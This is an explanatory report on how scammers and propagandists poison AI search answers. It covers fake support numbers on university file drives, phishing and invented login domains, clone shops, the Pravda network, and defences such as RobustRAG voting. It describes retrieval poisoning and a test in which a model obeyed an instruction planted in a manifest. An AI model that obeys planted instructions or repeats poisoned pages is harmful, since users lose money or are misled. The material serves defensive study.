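Accounts differ on how the documents get onto trusted websites. Couch-Friedman writes that scammers hack into the sites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and add PDFs, which they hide from the administrators. Bullock, in *SEO Poisoning*, a post for the security company ZeroFox, advises watching university and government sites that let outsiders upload files, where scammers wouldn't need to break in. Scammers may do both. Either way, they benefit from an established host, which made the largest difference in the 56-void experiment.

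### The same fraud in 2025

Scammers had been planting fake support numbers in ordinary Google results for years, according to Gizmodo. By August 2025, the numbers were also appearing in AI answers. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, records repeated cases and financial losses. A companion entry, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), adds that scammers had also exploited OpenAI's systems. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated, and they describe reported incidents, not tests.

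ZeroFox's analysts searched for a travel brand's contact number and found a PDF with a fake one on a University of Michigan file drive. Dozens of similar PDFs were on other university and government sites, often with a customer's question as the title. Scammers had also posted the material on the book-review site Goodreads and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Gemini and Google eventually presented one of the fake numbers as genuine.

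Bullock describes this as training language models to repeat false information, but the evidence fits retrieval at least as well, because an assistant that searches the web can find the PDFs when it answers.

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape published a report on fake airline numbers. When its researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservation number, the answer included a scam call centre's number. A question about British Airways also produced a fraudulent number, according to iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’*. Large airlines generally take calls, so genuine numbers probably existed. These cases therefore suggest that the fraud can work without a complete data void. Aurascape believed it had found the first real campaign of systematic manipulation, though individual victims had come forward months earlier.

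### What happened to people who called

One of those victims, Alex Rivlin, wanted help from the cruise line Royal Caribbean. The person who answered knew the exact pickup location and quoted accurate prices, so Rivlin gave his card details. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that he found fraudulent charges the next morning. A scammer can look up the same public information, so the correct details did not show that he was talking to the company.

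Hannon also got through immediately, to a man who promised to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He emailed her a card authorization form with the Swiss logo, and she signed it. American Express then notified her of a $4,500 charge from an online marketplace unconnected to the airline. She hung up and reported the fraud, but American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious.

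Couch-Friedman says that Hannon called "the number Google displayed" but does not specify whether it came from an AI Overview or an ordinary result, so the case is better evidence of how the fraud works on the phone than of what Google's AI did. She also reports, more generally, that both AI Overviews and AI Mode present scam numbers as official ones, and that she regularly helps travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a number from Google. Banks sometimes refund these losses, but she finds that they are doing so less often.

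As a consumer advocate, she hears from people who have run into trouble, so her cases can't show what share of callers lose money. A card company's records may not help much either, because they show who charged the card but not where the customer found the phone number.

### Web addresses that a model made up

An assistant can also send a customer to the wrong website. In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. The questions were ordinary ones, such as a request for the login site from someone who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 131 different hostnames, which belonged to 97 domains:

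- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 domains (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive.
- 5 domains (5%) belonged to unrelated, legitimate businesses.

The widely quoted figure of 34% combines the 28 and the 5. None of those 33 domains was a working phishing site, but a criminal could have registered some of the unclaimed ones and waited for visitors. The same weakness arises when a model invents the name of a software package instead of a web address.

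Netcraft's test counted each domain once, however often the models suggested it, so the data do not support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave the right address in 97 answers out of 100 and a different wrong one in each of the other three, 75% of its distinct domains would be wrong, but only 3% of users would receive a wrong address.

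Credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies. Netcraft says this is because the smaller organizations appear less often in training data, so the model is more likely to guess.

Netcraft also found a failure that involved live search. When someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link went to an imitation built with Google's free website tool, and the bank's own site appeared further down. Perplexity had retrieved a page that existed, so the model didn't invent the link.

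The same report describes a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, that sent users' payments to an attacker. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. At least five programmers copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of these projects showed signs that their programmers had used AI coding tools, but that doesn't prove an assistant suggested the fake interface.

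### From invented addresses to retrieved ones

In June 2026, Netcraft ran a new test with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked them nearly 3,000 questions, worded as a customer might word them, about where to log in to some of the world's biggest banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports 2,905 responses with 20,706 links. Of the responses, 1.7% contained a malicious link, and 0.28% of all the links were malicious.

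That is about 49 responses and 58 malicious links, so a typical bad answer had one malicious link among about seven. Its position matters because many people will try the first link. In a Copilot answer that Netcraft published, the first link led to a phishing page posing as Wells Fargo. Perplexity returned the most malicious results, but Netcraft gives no rate for each assistant.

The 34% and 1.7% figures measure different things, so the drop does not mean that assistants became twenty times safer. The first is the share of distinct domains that the brand did not own, and the second is the share of answers that contained malicious links. Netcraft has not published a 2026 figure for all the wrong domains, and the 2025 list of 97 domains contained no active phishing sites.

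Netcraft sees a shift from invented addresses to criminal sites that assistants find on the live web. Part of this shift comes from the design of the tests, because the 2025 models answered without browsing and could only remember or invent an address, while all four products tested in 2026 searched the web. But consumer assistants now search routinely, so the 2026 test is closer to what people experience. Registering invented domains in advance therefore protects a brand less than it might have in 2025.

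Netcraft expects attackers to rely increasingly on GEO, and cites a Fudan University study of AI search. The systems in that study filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-engine manipulation, but techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Netcraft describes this result as applying to manipulated content in general, while SecurityLab's *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (2026) presents it in its headline as a method that doubles phishing's chances of appearing in ChatGPT. Netcraft did not measure how many of its 58 malicious links appeared because of GEO.

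The 1.7% figure may also be too low for customers of small banks. The 2026 test used large brands, whose genuine login pages are easy to find, while a credit union has fewer genuine pages to compete with an imitation.

### Fake shops

Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026, and its larger rival Next absorbed it. The brand no longer had its own website, but shoppers kept looking for one. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that in June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT's shopping answers linking to clones of the old site. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment, delivered nothing and stole the buyer's card details.

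This is a data void left by a company that disappeared. Everything written about the brand when it was doing well is still online, and all of it makes the shop look real.

Ask Silver also found clones of Dunelm, a home-furnishings chain that still has an official site, so a missing website can't be the whole explanation. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT. However, Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) reports that the fake sites appeared as sources for the answers, which suggests that they came from live search. Ask Silver's finding shows that ChatGPT gave out such links, but not how often.

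The best available rates for fake shops come from the Podqi study, which collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026. About 9% of the answers contained a risky site, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). The study counted impersonators, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains as risky. An abandoned domain is harmless at first, but a scammer may later buy it. The 9% includes answers that warned against the site, so the share that could mislead a shopper was somewhat lower.

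The rate rose to 16% for questions about international delivery and regional websites. Many brands have no country-specific site, so a shopper who asks for one is wrongly assuming it exists, like a Swiggy customer who asks for a phone number. Answers sometimes included a made-up regional shop for a brand that had none. One Perplexity answer listed an unrelated site as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy, with a guarantee that its goods were authentic.

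Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%. The assistants may have improved, or some of the sites may have closed. Podqi's results do not distinguish between these explanations, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

Once an assistant has found a fake company, it may recommend it even when the search results also include good competitors. The marketing agency Fractl put an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left the company out and explained that it could not verify it.

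Shopping agents add risk because they can pay as well as recommend. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models completed 6,156 shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus never did. The spread between models suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal when an agent can make purchases, though the 37% does not measure how often agents encounter fake deals on the real web.

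### How far the rates can be trusted

Most of these figures come from companies that sell related services: Netcraft and ZeroFox remove fraudulent sites for their clients, Podqi protects brands from counterfeits, and Aurascape sells AI security. They can find scams that outsiders would miss, but they also choose the questions and have a commercial reason to publicize bad answers.

Tests by Luo and colleagues give some independent academic support. The researchers found a rate far above Netcraft's 1.7%, largely because they built their questions from known malicious websites.

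| Test | What the researchers asked about | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2025 | Login pages of 50 brands | Distinct domains the brand did not own | 34% |
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | Subjects of 100 malicious websites | Responses with a malicious link | 47% |
| Netcraft, 2026 | Login pages of large banks and shops | Responses with a malicious link | 1.7% |
| Podqi, 2026 | Where to buy 151 brands | Answers with a risky shop | About 9% |

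None of these rates describes a typical user, because the researchers did not draw their questions from a representative sample of what people ask. They also did not record how many people clicked a link or lost money.

Most of the evidence on false phone numbers from outside the security business comes from individual cases such as Hannon's and Rivlin's, which confirm that people lose money or come close to it. Louise Baxter of National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, called the appearance of scam sites in AI results "worrying", but she was responding to Ask Silver's findings and did not report a separate test.

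The Dark Sourcery and Aurascape reports, as the press describes them, give no rate at which answers contain false numbers. Researchers could measure this rate by asking AI assistants for the contact details of a random sample of companies, including some without a phone line, and checking every answer with the company.

### What the companies replied

The Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

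These replies are the researchers' accounts of how the companies answered bug reports, though Globes presents them as a denial of liability. Neither company is quoted on whether it would owe a defrauded caller anything. In its reply, Google decided only whether the finding qualifies for that program. Diehl's demonstration against Copilot raises the same classification problem.

Answers do vary, as OpenAI says and as they did from day to day in the 56-void experiment, but even an occasional false answer can expose the person who receives it to fraud. Suppose an assistant gives a scam number in 5% of its answers to a question. An engineer who asks ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing the number, although 50 of every 1,000 customers who ask will get it. Reports of such answers need to include how often they appear when the question is repeated many times, much as Chen and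 Zhu recommend for legal evidence in China.

Most of the impersonated companies also declined to act. Several told the researchers that nobody had breached their systems, so the problem was neither their responsibility nor something they could solve. But an airline can publish a clear page that gives its current number or states that it has none, which Google and OpenAI cannot do for it.

The AI companies responded more fully to Podqi's shopping study. Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is completely accurate.

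## Do chatbots repeat propaganda because of data voids?

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in 33% of their answers. Later that year, academic researchers tested four of the same chatbots and found that only 5% of answers supported such claims. The researchers attributed the problem to data voids, whereas NewsGuard had blamed a deliberate campaign to influence AI.

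### The Pravda network

The websites belong to the Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth". Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines* reports that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024 and that a company in Crimea runs it. Almost all of the sites' articles are copied and translated from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin bloggers. The sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone visits them.

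In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was targeting language models instead of human readers. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with claims in the hope that language models will absorb and repeat them. The pages can reach a model through its training data or a live search.

NewsGuard's report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan is known for a different set of fake news sites from the Pravda network, so his remark is only indirect evidence of what the network's owners want.

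NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither, as Gizmodo reported.

### The second test

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts. They adapted five from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The other five closely followed details in Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. On 22 April 2025 they gave each chatbot every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

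Of the chatbots' answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of those citations, the obscure prompts produced 20, and the prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Since the sites appeared only where good coverage was scarce, the researchers considered data voids the better explanation.

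### Why the figures differ

The two tests differ widely on how often the chatbots endorsed the claims, but much less on how often Pravda pages turned up. Andreyeva reports that 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers (12%) linked to one, compared with 8% in the second test.

The 33% partly reflects how the questions are worded. NewsGuard uses a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from a "malign actor" who wants misinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says the last two are deliberate, because some users have fixed views and propagandists use chatbots. That is a fair reason to test them, but including them makes the 33% a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

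The wording of a question can affect how often chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources. In a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation, chatbots cited these sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, 18% for biased questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*).

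The tests also used different counting rules. NewsGuard counts an answer that repeats a false claim as misinformation even if it adds a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. This probably explains a small part of the gap. In a similar NewsGuard audit from 2024, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to a breakdown republished by BHRRC, a business and human rights organization. Leaving out the 29 would lower the rate from 32% to 27%.

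Outsiders cannot work out how much each difference contributes, because NewsGuard has not published its full set of prompts or each chatbot's score, though it offers prompts to researchers who ask. The choice of claims may also matter a great deal. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20% for false claims in the news generally, and its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives 35% for the following month. The chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month.

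NewsGuard is not known to have replied directly to Alyukov and colleagues. It says in its FAQ that later replications often give different results because fact-checks have appeared and companies have updated their chatbots. The second test took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so these changes could account for some of the difference in results.

### Does an obscure question rule out manipulation?

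A successful campaign could produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. If chatbots find the Pravda network's pages through search, they will use them most often on topics that few other pages cover. The absence of Pravda links on well-known topics is evidence that no campaign has changed the chatbots' answers in general, but it is not evidence against a campaign that fills data voids, because such a campaign would not affect those topics.

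The obscure prompts also closely matched the wording of Pravda stories. In the 56-void experiment, planted pages got through more often when the question contained phrases from them. Alyukov and colleagues did not report how many reliable pages existed for each prompt, so some of the effect they attribute to scarcity may come from the matching wording. Asking about well-covered events in Pravda's words, and about obscure events in neutral words, would help separate the effects of scarcity and wording.

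Data voids explain the Pravda citations better than they explain the false answers. The published percentages imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support the claim. The other 17 may have drawn on different websites or on training data, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that the chatbot made something up.

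Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, a network that publishes millions of articles can fill some data voids without targeting them, and whoever invented a story may have created the void before the network copied it.

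### A yacht, a villa and a pilot who did not exist

Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, spread stories that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had used stolen Western aid to buy luxury property. Sadeghi (2025), in the Lawfare article *AI and Data Voids*, lists supposed purchases including the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus, the Tenuta il Palagio villa in Tuscany and a superyacht called My Legacy. Fringe websites repeated these names alongside Zelenskyy's. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the corruption stories, several presented them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

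Many pages discuss Zelenskyy, but until a fact-checker investigates, honest writers have no reason to connect him with the yacht "My Legacy". The people who made up the story that he bought it therefore created a data void, like the one formed by combining the well-documented Azure with the imaginary Quorvane connector. The yacht's exact name also helps them, because someone who has heard the rumour is likely to search for that name and find the pages that use it.

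Sadeghi's other example is Jepp Hansen, a Danish fighter pilot who supposedly died in a Russian strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military said it had no such F-16 instructor. Chatbots from You.com and Meta still repeated the story.

Both explanations are true in these cases, because someone set out to deceive and the lack of other pages helped the deception reach the chatbots. NewsGuard itself has pointed to scarcity. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, argues in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news that models access.

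Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025), who call the problem grooming, found much the same pattern as Alyukov and colleagues. In *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*, they asked GPT-4o whether the well-documented massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. It firmly denied that it was, without citing Pravda or reporting a search. When they asked about a less-discussed missile strike on the city of Sumy in April 2025, it cited a Pravda article from October 2024 about other strikes there.

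### Audits since the dispute began

Newer audits have used many more questions, or chosen them more deliberately. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe software that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They argue that earlier audits used too few questions and therefore overstated the problem.

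The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on known data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) used ten false claims from the news, which were not necessarily all Russian.

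| Audit | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeated a false claim | Over 28% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Repeated a contested or false claim from a known data void | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

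GDI's 70% and Greene and Shapiro's figure of under 10% can both be right if chatbots do badly in data voids but few questions fall into one. GDI also counted answers that repeated the claim while casting doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, no mainstream outlet had covered the capture because it had not happened. Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's claim but said it found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times and sometimes found no evidence of a capture, but sometimes stated it as fact.

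GDI did not compare these answers with answers about well-covered topics. However, NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test with NewsGuard, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of false narratives, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

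The Latvian study's results are harder to explain with data voids, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The answers were also generally factual. Citing a state source is different from repeating a falsehood, and an assistant may have good reason to cite a Russian ministry for Russia's position. These sources did not become more common before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blamed the way assistants select sources rather than coordinated interference.

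A topic can also be well documented for people but not for an assistant. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that quality newspapers often charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media is free. This might explain some of the Latvian citations, though the published summary of the study that reported them does not mention it.

Scarcity can also depend on language. Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in languages such as Gaelic and Finnish. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which all have large news industries.

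Pravda sites accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian study, and ISD found just two links to them. But these counts can miss propaganda on other websites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a list of known propaganda domains missed most of the pages that supported Russian narratives. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian disinformation from other sites.

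### Did the claims come from search or from training?

If a chatbot repeats a claim newer than its training data, the claim must have come from search. In November 2025, Andreyeva asked four chatbots about a new story from the Pravda network claiming that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Zelenskyy. Perplexity confirmed the story and cited sites from the network, while Gemini called it unverified and probably part of an information operation. A week later, Perplexity said that no reliable source had confirmed the story.

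Researchers could ask the same model about an older claim with search on and then off. If the model repeats the claim only with search on, it probably got the claim from search results. If it repeats the claim with search off, it may have learned it in training or may be agreeing with a leading question. Testing a similar false claim that nobody has ever published would help distinguish between these two explanations.

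A missing link does not show that a claim came from training, since GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Logs of every page an assistant retrieved would be better evidence, but AI companies hold them. Maristany de las Casas says limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

Researchers can also remove suspect sites from the search results. When GDI blocked 191 sites, the number of Claude's answers whose search results included any of them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. This does not show that Claude had learned the claims in training, because other websites may carry them too.

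State media can influence models through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training collection to material coordinated by the Chinese state. They then trained an open model further on such material. When they used as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. But the researchers measured favourable attitudes, not belief in specific false stories, and they studied media that a government controls at home, not websites built to attract AI crawlers.

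Corrections may reach models the same way. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabrications from influence operations. The models rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. They also echoed the wording of fact-checks published before their training ended. Fact-checkers may choose more prominent stories, which models could reject for other reasons, so the gap alone does not show how much the fact-checks helped.

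Pravda pages could also enter training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used them as sources, and developers often train models on Wikipedia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports filtering the network's sites out of the model's training data as a precaution.

No known study has tested whether training on Pravda articles makes a model repeat their claims. Researchers could adapt Waight and colleagues' method by training one copy of an open model on a few thousand Pravda articles and another copy on unrelated news, then questioning both with search switched off.

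## What protects an assistant when good sources are scarce?

Most defences against a planted page compare it with something else, such as other pages on the subject or what the model learned in training. In a data void there may be nothing to compare it with, so a defence that does well on popular questions can fail completely.

### Filling the void before anyone asks

The most direct defence is to publish a reliable page on the subject. A medicines regulator could say it has no record of Ulvexa, and an airline could say it has no phone line. The page has to use the misleading name or question, because the assistant will search for those words. Such a page can take effect quickly, since Google indexed pages on the established site within two days in the 56-void experiment.

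*LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends that search companies work with reputable news organizations to fill voids in advance, and calls for more support for journalism and academic research. Search companies are well placed to choose which subjects to cover because they can see which increasingly popular queries return little. But nobody can write in advance about a name that an attacker hasn't invented yet. And when an official page and a planted page both exist, the assistant still has to determine which is reliable.

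A website can also publish a summary of itself for AI systems, for example in the llms.txt format, which contains a short overview and a list of links. Microsoft could in principle use such a file, known as a manifest, to list every genuine Azure connector, and an assistant could then check whether the Quorvane connector was listed. However, the format only records what a publisher says about itself, and the Ulvexa seller could publish a manifest too.

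Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, tested what happens when a manifest is wrong. They asked GPT-4.1 mini 24 factual questions about eight companies, including Stripe and Asana. The model always received a summary of the company's real documentation, which contained the right answer. In one condition, it also received a manifest to which the researchers had added a wrong answer, half the time as a plain false statement and half the time with an instruction to the model.

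The model answered 21 of the 24 questions wrong, although every request included an instruction to treat retrieved material as untrusted. Eight of the wrong answers cited the genuine documentation, which contradicted them. When software discarded the manifest's text and passed on only its approved links, the researchers found no wrong answers of this kind. This result was almost guaranteed, because the attack was in the discarded text.

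Accurate manifests made little difference because the model already had the facts it needed, so the experiment can't show whether they would help in a data void. It was also small, with one model and one answer per question, and it didn't include live search.

For now, assistants seem to make little use of llms.txt files. Qian and colleagues cite data from Ahrefs, which found the files on about 38,000 of 137,210 websites. On 97% of those 38,000 sites, nothing requested the file in May 2026. Google says its search ignores llms.txt when ranking pages.

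### Judging pages by their source

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Search. The update added no new rules, according to PPC Land (2026). Under the policies, spam now includes attempts to manipulate those answers, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Lowering a page's rank may have no effect in a data void, because a page with no competitors still comes first.

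The policies already ban several tricks that help planted pages, such as adding pages to a hacked website or buying an expired domain for its reputation. They also restrict outside articles that a site hosts mainly so they can benefit from its ranking. But sites designed for user posts, such as forums, are exempt from that restriction, and GEO vendors publish on similar sites.

Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its website. This spares a newspaper from proving itself with every article. The presumption may also help explain why Gemini let through so many planted pages on the established site.

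An SEO specialist quoted in *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026) thinks Google and ChatGPT may also be quietly leaving companies out of answers when they suspect self-promotion. Google told the same reporter that its policy edit did not change its approach. That week, another specialist got Google to describe him as good at building sandcastles. In October, Google's John Mueller said its systems would eventually catch up with tactics such as ranked lists, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*.

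OpenAI's March 2026 update to ChatGPT's web answers and Microsoft's June notice about a command injection in Copilot are less relevant to data voids because neither addressed scarce sources.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes RAGRank, a retrieval system that includes a source's authority in each document's score. If the score only decides the order of documents, it has the same weakness as a lower Google ranking. To protect an assistant in a data void, the system would also need a minimum score, and would have to give the model no documents when every page fell below it.

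A list of approved sources has a similar effect, and it works no matter how few pages cover a topic. Suppose an employer limits its copilot to Microsoft's official documentation and the company's own manuals. An employee who asks about the Quorvane connector gets no installation steps, because the attacker's pages are not on the list.

The list of approved sources has to be precise, because approving a whole domain approves everything that outsiders can post there. Criminals put the fake OpenClaw installer on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and scammers uploaded PDFs with false phone numbers to a University of Michigan file drive. A company's own manuals also need protection if hundreds of people can edit them.

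### Recognizing copies and coordinated accounts

An assistant that requires two sources for a claim has to check whether they are independent. In the Chinese GEO network, Tang and colleagues found that 751 articles on 215 accounts used the same template for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products. They recommend that assistants merge near-identical titles and copies before writing an answer, and consider the account's history as well as the site's reputation. Merging would leave the Ulvexa seller with fewer pages that look like independent sources, but the remaining page could still supply the answer.

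The rule for spotting network accounts could produce far more false alarms than correct flags on a platform where most accounts are ordinary. In a labelled sample, it found 92.3% of the network accounts, and 92.3% of the accounts it flagged were correct. But the sample contained very few ordinary accounts, and the rule flagged most of them. The rule also relies on detecting coordination, so it would miss an attacker who publishes a single page from a single account.

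Defences that look for groups of similar documents have the same limitation. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, sorts the rest into clusters by meaning and discards suspicious clusters. It becomes less reliable when it retrieves only a few planted documents, and it may discard legitimate documents that agree closely. Merging copies is safer for legitimate articles because it keeps one copy of each.

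### How voting defeats one bad page among ten

RobustRAG prevents a bad page from influencing how the model reads the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a version that works by counting words:

1. The model answers the question once for each retrieved page, seeing only that page. If the page has nothing relevant, it should say "I don't know".
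2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A page that repeats a word a hundred times still gets one vote for it.
3. The software drops keywords with too few votes.
4. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

For short answers, the number of votes a keyword needs is:

votes needed = the smaller of 0.2 × n and 3

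Here n is the number of pages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". Suppose someone asks which company runs Azure. Nine pages lead to the answer "Microsoft" and a planted page leads to "Quorvane". All ten pages produced an answer, so n is 10 and a keyword needs two votes (0.2 × 10) to be kept. "Quorvane" has only one vote and is dropped, which leaves "Microsoft" with nine.

Suppose the question is who makes the Quorvane connector. The search again returns ten pages, but nine are about other parts of Azure and produce "I don't know". Only the attacker's page produces an answer, so n is 1 and a keyword needs 0.2 votes. The attacker's one vote exceeds that, so the final answer contains only the attacker's claim.

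The table shows what happens in between, assuming that the honest pages agree with each other and the planted pages do too.

| Pages that produce an answer | Planted pages among them | Votes needed | Keywords that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | Honest only |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | Honest only |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Honest and planted |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Honest and planted |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Planted only |

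With these settings, the filter removes a lone planted claim only if at least six pages produce an answer. When both kinds of keyword remain, the model receives them in alphabetical order, without the vote counts that would show which answer had more support.

Xiang and colleagues lower the requirement when few pages produce an answer because the filter might otherwise remove every keyword. Always requiring two votes would block the lone attacker, but also a correct answer found only on a small town's website. The researchers acknowledge that the method can work only if useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. They consider this assumption reasonable for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results, but in a data void an attacker can control them all.

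The method works well on ordinary questions. The researchers took 100 questions from a collection about recent news, retrieved ten pages for each through Google, and added one poisoned passage. A small Mistral model gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time without the defence and 15% of the time with keyword voting.

They also calculated that, for this model, the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote on one of the ten pages. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten pages were malicious. In the tests they timed, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

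Newer methods improve on these results but have also been tested mainly where honest documents are plentiful. *RAGSentinel* (2026) reduced the success of the PoisonedRAG attack to 3% in one comparison, against 6% for RobustRAG and 38% with no defence. The paper varied the number of retrieved documents from 8 to 18 but poisoned only one each time. *PRA-RAG* (2026) uses eight documents by default and poisons 20% of them, rounded down, which is also one.

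### Defences that look beyond the other pages

A system can also examine each document on its own. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) retrieves extra documents, then filters them by how similar they are to each other and by how unusual their wording is to a language model. The wording check can be run on a single page, but it might miss pages like those in the 56-void experiment, which ChatGPT wrote in fluent, professional prose.

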